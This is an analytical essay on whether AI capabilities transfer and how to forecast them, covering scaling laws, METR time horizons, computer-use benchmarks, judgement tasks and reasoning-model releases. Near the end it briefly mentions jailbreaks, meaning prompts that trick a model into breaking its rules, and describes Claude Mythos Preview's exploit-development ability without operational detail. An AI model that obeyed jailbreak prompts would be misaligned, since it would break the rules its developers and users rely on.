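This is still harder than finding a correlation, because a flexible enough formula can match any table after the fact. A formula that combines seven benchmark scores has eight adjustable numbers, one weight per benchmark and a constant. It can reproduce the agentic scores of eight models exactly, even if someone made those scores up at random, but it would probably be badly wrong about a ninth model. Researchers therefore hold some models out, fit the formula on the rest, and check its predictions for the held-out models. With actual scores $y$, predictions $\hat{y}$ and an average score $\bar{y}$, the usual measure is

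$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect set of predictions gets 1. Predicting the average for every model gets 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

The difficulty of prediction also depends on which models researchers hold out. Models picked at random mostly fall between the ones used to fit the formula. The strongest models are harder to predict because the formula has to extrapolate, and models that don't exist yet are harder still because researchers can't adjust the method to match their scores. Even a successful forecast isn't evidence of transfer, since developers may have kept improving both capabilities separately.

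### Observational scaling laws

An influential early attempt came from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They wanted to predict complicated abilities, including agentic ones, from cheap standard benchmarks. They began with 77 base models, which have been through pretraining but not instruction tuning, and ran a PCA on their scores for knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and similar skills. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. A model's positions on those components, $S_1$ to $S_3$, then go into an S-curve:

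$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(w_1 S_1 + w_2 S_2 + w_3 S_3 + c)$$

The formula has only four numbers to fit for each new task, so it can match noise much less closely than a formula with a separate weight for every benchmark.

For agentic work, Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure with instruction-tuned models and two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The formula accurately predicted the held-out scores from models that did much worse. That was an impressive extrapolation in 2024, but the evidence is only three scores from two models.

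HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, had a large weight in both agentic predictions. Developers who improved programming may have improved agentic skills separately, so the weights can't establish that better programming makes a better agent.

Ruan and colleagues had far more data for text tasks such as multiplication and unscrambling words, where models seemed to go suddenly from failure to success. They fitted their curves on weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. The three components predicted these scores much better than training compute did, probably because model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions for these tasks held up. This is the strictest kind of test, but it did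 not cover agents.

### Predicting time horizons from the ECI

Ho and colleagues tried something similar with the single capability score behind the ECI. They took the models with a METR time horizon, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and predicted the rest. The held-out $R^2$ was 0.85. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes and capability $C$ on the paper's original scale, is

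$$\text{horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

For GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, the formula predicts a horizon of 3.8 minutes, compared with about 4 in METR's data. It predicts 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with a measured 59, and about three hours for GPT-5, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes. These errors are small relative to the roughly 35-fold difference in horizon between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but errors of this size could easily reverse the order of two current models.

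Single benchmarks generally did worse than the index. GPQA Diamond had an $R^2$ of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-Bench Verified had a negative $R^2$, which is surprising because it tests software work, the main subject of METR's tasks. FrontierMath had an $R^2$ of 0.97, but on only about ten models. Six benchmarks beat the index, each on at most 13 models, about half as many as the index had.

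The index has an advantage simply because it combines many tests. Suppose all benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.73, the median in Epoch AI's matrix. One benchmark then explains 53% of the variance in another ($0.73^2$). The average of ten others explains about 70%, because the peculiarities of individual tests partly cancel out. We would therefore expect an index of any correlated tests to predict better than a single test, whatever causes the correlation.

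A high $R^2$ also depends on having very different models in the table. If the spread of horizons were half as wide and the errors stayed the same size, the $R^2$ of 0.85 would fall to 0.40, and at a third of the spread it would be negative.

Forecasts for particular models are a better check. *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads*, from Aigazine, reports that in December 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to predict METR time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 is 293 minutes, or 4.9 hours, nearly double the forecast. The forecast may have been too low because Claude models are better at agentic software work than their general level suggests. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a gain of 5 points roughly doubled the time horizon, so underestimating the ability that METR's tasks require by about 5 points would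 be enough to explain the error.

Anthropic has since begun publishing its own version of the index, which adds results from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, uses values read from Anthropic's chart and reports an $R^2$ above 0.99 with the logarithm of the 50% horizon. This $R^2$ was calculated on the same models used for the fit, so it isn't comparable with the 0.85 for held-out models. The forecast 50% horizons were 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Both are longer than METR's tasks can measure reliably, but the forecasts at 80% success, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, are short enough to measure.

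The inputs to a forecast of one score from another can change between releases. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Anthropic calculated its index for Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations instead of 25. All the earlier values changed slightly, so the consultant had to refit the relationship between the index and time horizon.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon is also problematic. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They allowed the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI to curve to fit the data, and this curve predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one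 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A line fitted partly to models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes will tend to predict too much growth beyond that range.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how hard tasks are from which models solve them, then converts difficulty into human time, so that researchers don't have to time people on every new benchmark. The flat stretch could also affect this conversion, because if 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, researchers can't tell them apart by difficulty alone.

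### APTBench and the range of scores

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared base models' scores on MMLU (general knowledge), EvalPlus (programming) and GSM8K (school arithmetic) with their instruction-tuned versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified (software tasks). All three correlations were weak, which is nearly the opposite of what Ruan and colleagues concluded. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

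A narrow range of scores explains some of this. Qin and colleagues wrote two sets of questions, one on software engineering and one on online research. Across the 14 base models in their tables, which range from tiny to some of the largest available, average scores on the two sets have a rank correlation of 0.88. Among the four best models on software engineering, which all scored between 49 and 53, the correlation is −0.2. Four models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but the example shows that a strong correlation can disappear when the models' scores are close together.

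However, the narrow range of MMLU scores can't easily explain a 30-point spread on SWE-bench. If one ability determined both scores, models that were almost equal on MMLU should have been fairly close on SWE-bench too. On an S-curve, going from 86% to 88% takes 0.18 units of log-odds, while going from 35% to 65% takes 1.24. SWE-bench's slope would have to be seven times as steep as MMLU's for the same difference in ability to produce both spreads. The six models more likely differed in something that MMLU doesn't measure.

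Agentic training likely explains the difference between the two results. Ruan and colleagues took standard benchmark scores and agent test scores from the same tuned models, which were built when developers did much less training on agent tasks. Qin and colleagues measured general skills before tuning and agentic skills after it, so anything a developer did in between could change the agentic score without affecting the general one. The two results are therefore compatible. General ability predicted agentic performance across a wide range of 2023 models, but it was a poor guide to which of several similar models would become the best agent after further training.

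Qin and colleagues instead turned successful agent runs into questions that a base model can answer. A question might show the first few steps of a repair and offer several plans for the next one, or require the exact command that comes next. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with the tuned models' SWE-bench results. Some of that correlation is expected, because part of the software set comes from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same collection of tasks as SWE-bench Verified. But scores on the online-research questions, which have no such overlap, also correlated strongly with SWE-bench results. The comparison with MMLU isn't quite fair, because several models in the first analysis had no public base version and were left out of the second.

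The researchers attribute most of the differences between similar-sized models to training data. Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher than SmolLM3-3B on the software questions and 49% higher on the research ones. Nobody varied the data while keeping everything else fixed, so this explanation is plausible, but the results don't measure transfer.

### Abilities that developers train less directly

Scores in mathematics, coding and agentic work may predict one another because developers put great effort into all three. Creativity is a more informative case, because a program can't check a story's originality as easily as it can check a proof or a piece of code. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of text tasks in six areas, from brainstorming and scientific ideas to metaphor and humour. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance across the six areas, which implies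 that scores in these areas correlate with each other at around 0.8.

Overall creativity correlated at about 0.75 with an index of agentic ability, and less strongly with competition mathematics. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 means that a model above average on the agentic index has a 77% chance of being above average in creativity. The index is therefore a useful but far from certain predictor, and the correlation describes models already in the table rather than held-out ones. The correlation with competition mathematics may be weaker because some developers have trained heavily for it, which would raise those scores without changing creativity.

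Beaty and colleagues also changed the set-up while keeping the model the same. Telling a model to "be creative" raised its scores far more than switching on its reasoning did. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't seem to explain the link between creativity and the other capabilities.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of untrained abilities. First, AI judges scored 24 of the 67 datasets. The researchers corrected for how lenient each judge was, but if all the judges prefer the polished style of strong models, the correction won't remove that bias. Second, creativity isn't wholly untrained, since developers have commercial reasons to improve their models' writing.

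Predictions based on models' coding scores would have been too optimistic for some of METR's newest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

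### Predicted horizons and work inside AI companies

The most demanding use of these forecasts is predicting how AI performs in real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, provides data on this from its researchers' use of coding agents. The agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

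In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses this data and figures from Google to test the horizon forecasts. He extrapolates METR horizons from the ECI for the models the companies were using. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

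However, the two kinds of horizon measure task length differently. METR uses the time skilled people take when they are new to the material, while OpenAI uses the time its own researchers would take, and they already know their code. If OpenAI's researchers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, as the maintainers of METR's code were, a task that takes a researcher 12 minutes would count as one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2- and 7-fold.

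The tasks differ too. METR writes complete instructions and an automatic scoring rule for each task, and people have shown that most of them can be done. Researchers at a company delegate work as it comes up, including work that has vague goals or may turn out to be impossible. They also choose which tasks to delegate, and may keep the ones they expect an agent to fail.

However, the way success is defined can inflate the company figures. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, notes that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If many of those were failures, the true success rate is lower. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, also counted some tasks that people had helped with, whereas METR's agents work without such help. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents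 spent four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right index for the purpose. The misses on Claude Opus 4.5 and the bend that Nguyen and Fithian found both suggest that the choice of index matters. But a 33-fold error would correspond to about 25 ECI points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a poor choice of index is unlikely to explain it alone.

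A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead could affect the larger ratios, which compare OpenAI and Google with the best model from any developer. It can't explain the 33 and 41, because those use each company's own models.

The third objection, about impossible tasks, is more serious. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks can't be done by anyone. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. An agent with the slope that fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches 80% on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but 94% only on tasks a sixteenth as long. The impossible tasks would therefore make its measured 80% horizon four times shorter, even though the agent was no less capable. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent that ever failed a possible task would have no 80% horizon.

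OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. Success falls from 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, which are roughly 14 times as long. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, a less than fivefold increase in length would produce the same fall. Many failures on short tasks therefore seem to have causes other than length, such as impossible requests, missing information or weaknesses in particular skills. Even a 15% share of impossible tasks, together with the difference between insiders and newcomers, could account for the whole 33-fold gap. But nobody has published that share, so this is only a possible explanation.

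Naam still has a strong practical point, because a company deciding what to delegate needs to know how often AI succeeds on the company's own messy tasks. A forecast from the ECI through METR's tasks would badly overstate that rate. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, reached a similarly restrained overall conclusion that AI was automating some components of AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole process.

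## Which capabilities improve faster, and whether the slow ones catch up

A capability can be far behind the others and still improve as fast as they do. A forecast can therefore overstate how well AI does a company's own work today but be right about how fast AI is improving.

Suppose AI systems can finish four-hour programming tasks but only five-minute computer-use tasks, and both lengths double every four months. Programming is ahead by a factor of 48, or about 5.6 doublings, so computer use is about 22 months behind. A year later, the lengths are 32 hours for programming and 40 minutes for computer use, and the factor and the delay are unchanged. Computer use would catch up in about 22 months if its length doubled every two months instead, and would fall further behind if it doubled every eight. Scores on both tests rise in all three cases, so a high correlation between them across several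 years of models doesn't show whether the gap is shrinking, constant or growing.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared the levels and growth rates of time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. METR combined published scores with measurements or estimates of how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark published results for single tasks or difficulty groups, METR fitted its usual curve of success against task length. Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the time horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In those cases, METR assumed the average slope from its own software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then found the horizon that would produce the published score.

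For example, suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and an AI system completes 75% of them. With METR's slope, the system's 50% horizon is about 36 minutes. If the true slope is twice as steep, the horizon is 19 minutes. When METR tried the shortcut on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two. The errors can be larger when a horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

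Software, competition mathematics and science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on the computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena (a set of tasks on websites), were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method, doubled only about every 20 months. If another capability's horizon doubled every four months, the ratio between the two horizons would double every five months.

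METR doubted that inaccurate mouse clicks fully explained the weakness in computer use. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures it examined to such clicks, a problem developers could work on directly. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

METR decided that a time horizon made little sense for questions about videos. Answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps, so doubling the length adds little difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

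METR warned that results for individual benchmarks were noisy. Several benchmarks had no human timings, and for one mathematics set the times came from one METR researcher working through sample questions. Benchmark tasks are also cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Both would make AI progress look faster than it is across all kinds of work. Computer use was the only domain in the comparison with a very short horizon, so METR couldn't say whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

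### Computer use since 2025

Scores on OSWorld-Verified have since risen quickly. OpenAI reported 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. GPT-5.4 scored just above the human score of 72.4%, and later models have scored well above it. But beating people on tasks of about two minutes is little evidence about longer work.

The workflows in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours, are a better test of that. Between the best result in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1's, partial credit grew by a factor of 1.4, from 54.8% to 77.9%, while full completion doubled, from 20.6% to 41.7%. The rate of improvement therefore depends on which score is used, even on this one benchmark. Both increases are uncertain because Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading.

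The two scores also show that failures are concentrated in some workflows. If an agent had a 77.9% chance of passing each checkpoint independently, it would complete a workflow with the average 27 checkpoints about 0.1% of the time. Fable 5.1 completes 41.7% of them, so it gets everything right on many workflows and loses most of its credit on others.

METR's shortcut can put both versions of OSWorld on one scale. The estimates below treat every task as having the benchmark's median length and use METR's assumed slope. For OSWorld-Verified, they also include METR's correction for human failures, which raises the median from 2 to 2.8 minutes.

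| System | Benchmark | Tasks completed | Rough 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OSWorld-Verified | 47.3% | 2.4 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% | 23 minutes |
| Best configuration in June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0, modified | 41.7% | 65 minutes |

The two benchmarks give similar figures for mid-2026, 23 and 20 minutes, even though one has tasks about 50 times as long as the other. This is reassuring, but each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With a slope twice as steep, GPT-5.4's horizon would be about 5 minutes. The fourfold rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 also comes from a single developer, which may have started behind its competitors and concentrated on computer use between the two releases.

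The same multiple may also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Most of the growth in the table happened between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's software tasks hardly rises over that range. Nobody has tested whether screen tasks follow the same pattern. If they do, the recent gains in computer use were relatively easy to achieve, and the next tenfold increase will require much more improvement.

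### The software horizon and METR's November 2026 update

Whether computer use has been catching up also depends on how fast software horizons have grown. METR originally estimated that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Most of the difference came from changing the tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. Changing some of the tasks in one domain can shift the measured rate this much, so a 20% difference between two domains' rates is very weak evidence that one is improving faster.

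Errors in the measured human completion times seem to affect the estimated growth rate less than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. The public data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

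*WeirdML time horizons* estimated a doubling time of about five months on a different set of machine-learning problems. Its estimates of how long the tasks take humans came from language models, and they seemed far too high for the three tasks the researcher could check. If they were too high by a similar factor on every task, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be unaffected.

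By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

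The problem continued with later models. In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. The length of task that the best models can finish was doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), or growing roughly tenfold a year. This is slower than the 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1*, but the tasks are different, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the absolute length of task that models can finish is especially uncertain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can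 finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The software horizon in late 2026 was about one working week, or 40 hours, which is about 37 times the 65 minutes estimated for Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0. METR's cross-domain comparison put the gap at about 50 times as of March 2025. Both estimates could be off by a factor of two or more, so the ratios are practically the same. Computer use therefore seems to have improved about as fast as software work, without clearly catching up.

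METR couldn't rule out stagnation in computer use in 2025, but it is much easier to reject now. A 50-fold gap implied a computer-use horizon of just over a minute then. A system with that horizon would complete only about 2% of tasks as long as the typical OSWorld 2.0 workflow. The best systems now complete 20% to 40% of the workflows. Some of this improvement may come from coding, since agents can do many of these tasks by writing commands instead of clicking.

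### Tasks whose results are hard to check

METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing evaluations and grading philosophical arguments, and models did worse on them. Faisal also reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, which is still low but noticeably better than a year earlier, when METR rated every model "clearly below the bar". The update included too few judgement tasks to estimate how fast models are improving on them.

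Other METR results suggest that AI is weaker at this kind of work. Claude Mythos 5 did very well on the hard software tasks, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise. In an earlier study, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Automatic tests can miss faults that would stop someone from using the work, so high scores in software may partly reflect how easy the results are to check.

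A plausible reason for slower progress on such tasks is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes in its summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. For example, people may disagree about whether a new research direction was a good choice, and may not find out for years.

Faisal concludes from METR's update that AI is improving "far slower" where nobody can be sure what a good result looks like. That doesn't follow from the evidence in his article, which is mostly about how well models do now. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people often confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. However, he accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving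 more slowly than average, so the disagreement is partly about how much slower.

Todd's best example is LMCA, a set of more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Experts and models rate each argument, and a model scores well if its ratings are close to the experts'. Models have improved steadily for three years, and Todd extrapolates that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. This is compatible with METR's finding that models are still worse than people at grading such arguments. The two results may not be independent, though, because METR (2026) used LMCA in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

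Whether a 2028 date would put conceptual reasoning "a couple of years behind" depends on which capability it is compared with. In the four-axis analysis of benchmark scores, models had outscored every human group on science questions since 2023, which would put conceptual reasoning around five years behind. In agentic work, models were about level with skilled generalists in August 2026, which would make the delay less than two years, although generalists are a lower standard than experts. We also can't establish a rate from one delay without knowing whether the delay was shorter or longer at an earlier level of skill.

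LMCA is also easier to check than the work it represents. Once experts have rated the arguments, a program can score any number of models against those ratings. Recognising a good argument may also be easier than producing one, just as METR's staff could recognise a useful evaluation when models couldn't design one.

Another of Todd's examples is TasteVal, a test of research taste by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026). A model designs experiments for an open-ended AI research problem and interprets the results. The same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so better programming can't explain a better score. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task, and the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is strong evidence that some kinds of judgement can improve quickly. But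 each problem has a measurable goal, such as improving a model's score on a particular task, and the harder part of research taste may be deciding which goal is worth pursuing.

For law, Todd cites Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The two results come from separate leaderboards, and the earlier one is labelled version 1, so the tasks or the scoring may have changed. Even with identical tasks, a rise from zero doesn't give a growth rate, because models could have been improving for years before one completed a task.

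Todd's figures on use are weaker evidence. He reports that spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, and that books with substantial AI-generated text now account for about 10% of book revenue. These figures can rise quickly even if quality doesn't, because people may buy more of a product when it is cheaper or better known. Blind comparisons are more informative. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. That is surprisingly good for AI writing, but one quiz doesn't measure a trend, and choosing between short passages doesn't test whether a model can write a good novel.

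The evidence shows that AI also improves in some areas where results aren't easy to check. It can't establish whether improvement there is equally fast, because closeness to expert ratings, efficiency with computing power and the share of legal tasks completed have no common unit. The tests also don't include decisions that take months to prove right or wrong, and slow feedback is one of the main reasons to expect slower progress.

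Naam uses data from real work to argue that AI is improving much more slowly than forecasts suggest. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from March to October, the success rate without human help on OpenAI's longer tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

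These two trends are compatible. If we fit METR's type of curve to the two success rates for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, and would take around a year and a half to double at that rate. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures, though far outside the range of the data, are close to the 12 to 16 minutes that Naam's figures imply. On this estimate, agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones.

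Impossible or badly specified requests could produce this pattern, because they limit success on short tasks however capable the agents become. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would keep success rates down on tasks of every length. Naam is right that the reliability that companies care about has grown slowly, but this doesn't mean that the agents' underlying abilities have grown slowly too.

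In the same data, how easy a task is to check is a poor guide to how well models do it. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though a program can test whether that code works and how fast it runs, while deciding whether a training run is going wrong often requires judgement. Ease of checking may still affect how quickly models learn a skill.

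## What model releases show when one capability jumps or is held back

New model releases can sometimes show whether progress in one capability causes progress in another, which growth rates can't. If a developer changes one part of a model's training and several scores move, outsiders can treat the release as a natural experiment. The main limit is that developers rarely disclose everything they changed. For example, outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-5.4's large gain in computer use came from practice at operating software and how much from better reasoning. The well-known cases also aren't a representative sample, because people pay most attention to releases with surprising jumps.

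### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, after using large-scale reinforcement learning to train it to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the model reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming and beat people with PhDs on GPQA's science questions. Its score on a qualifying exam for the USA Math Olympiad would have placed it among the country's top 500 students.

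Writing didn't improve in the same way. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that human judges preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to the older GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. RL may help most where a program can check the answer. It's hard to say how much of the improvement was transfer, because OpenAI didn't publish the problems it trained on. The science result would be transfer if the training was all mathematics and code, but perhaps not if it included science questions.

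In o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) also credits reasoning for the model's resistance to known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The model could reason about OpenAI's safety policies while it answered. But a model can only reason about policies it has been taught or given, so OpenAI must have done some separate safety work too.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, disclosed much more about R1, which it released in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes how DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied RL directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and the right format, and a program checked the answers by matching them to reference answers or running the code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, began to check its own work and reconsider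 earlier steps without being shown how.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built the final R1 in stages that alternated supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). After a stage of RL on reasoning tasks alone, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, some unrelated to reasoning, to restore its general abilities. A final round of RL covered all kinds of requests. DeepSeek wouldn't have needed these last two stages if training on reasoning had improved everything else.

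Even the finished R1 had uneven capabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* lists weak structured output and an inability to use tools such as search engines and calculators as limitations. The original version of the paper also states that R1 was worse than DeepSeek-V3 at function calling, even though V3 was much weaker at reasoning. On software engineering benchmarks, R1 was not much better than V3. DeepSeek attributes this to having done little large-scale RL on software engineering, because each attempt takes so long to evaluate.

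V3 and R1 both started from V3-Base, so differences in pretraining can't explain this. A large improvement in reasoning did little for software work that DeepSeek had hardly trained the model to do. But weak function calling could have hidden a real gain, because an agent that can't reliably write commands in the required format will fail most tasks, however good its plans are.

Developers then began to train reasoning and tool use together. OpenAI used RL to teach o3, released in April 2025, when to call tools as well as how. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes the earlier Kimi K2-Thinking as capable of hundreds of reasoning steps. It also claims that RL on visual tasks transferred to text, raising K2.5's scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The order of events suggests that better reasoning didn't produce tool use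 on its own. We can't tell from these releases how much reasoning helps a model that already uses tools well, because both skills were changing at once.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks, and that its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, training in those areas transferred to security on a large scale.

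Outside tests confirm that the ability was real. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models in a field where AI was already improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a specialised version of the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

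Those benchmarks mostly test exploit development, which is turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI found the evidence much less clear for vulnerability discovery, which is finding the weakness in the first place. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to companies that searched for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a program that people and other AI tools had already searched heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

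This difference is weak evidence against Anthropic's account. A general improvement should help with discovery as well as exploits, but earlier models were already good at discovery, and there is no unsaturated benchmark for measuring how much better the new one was.

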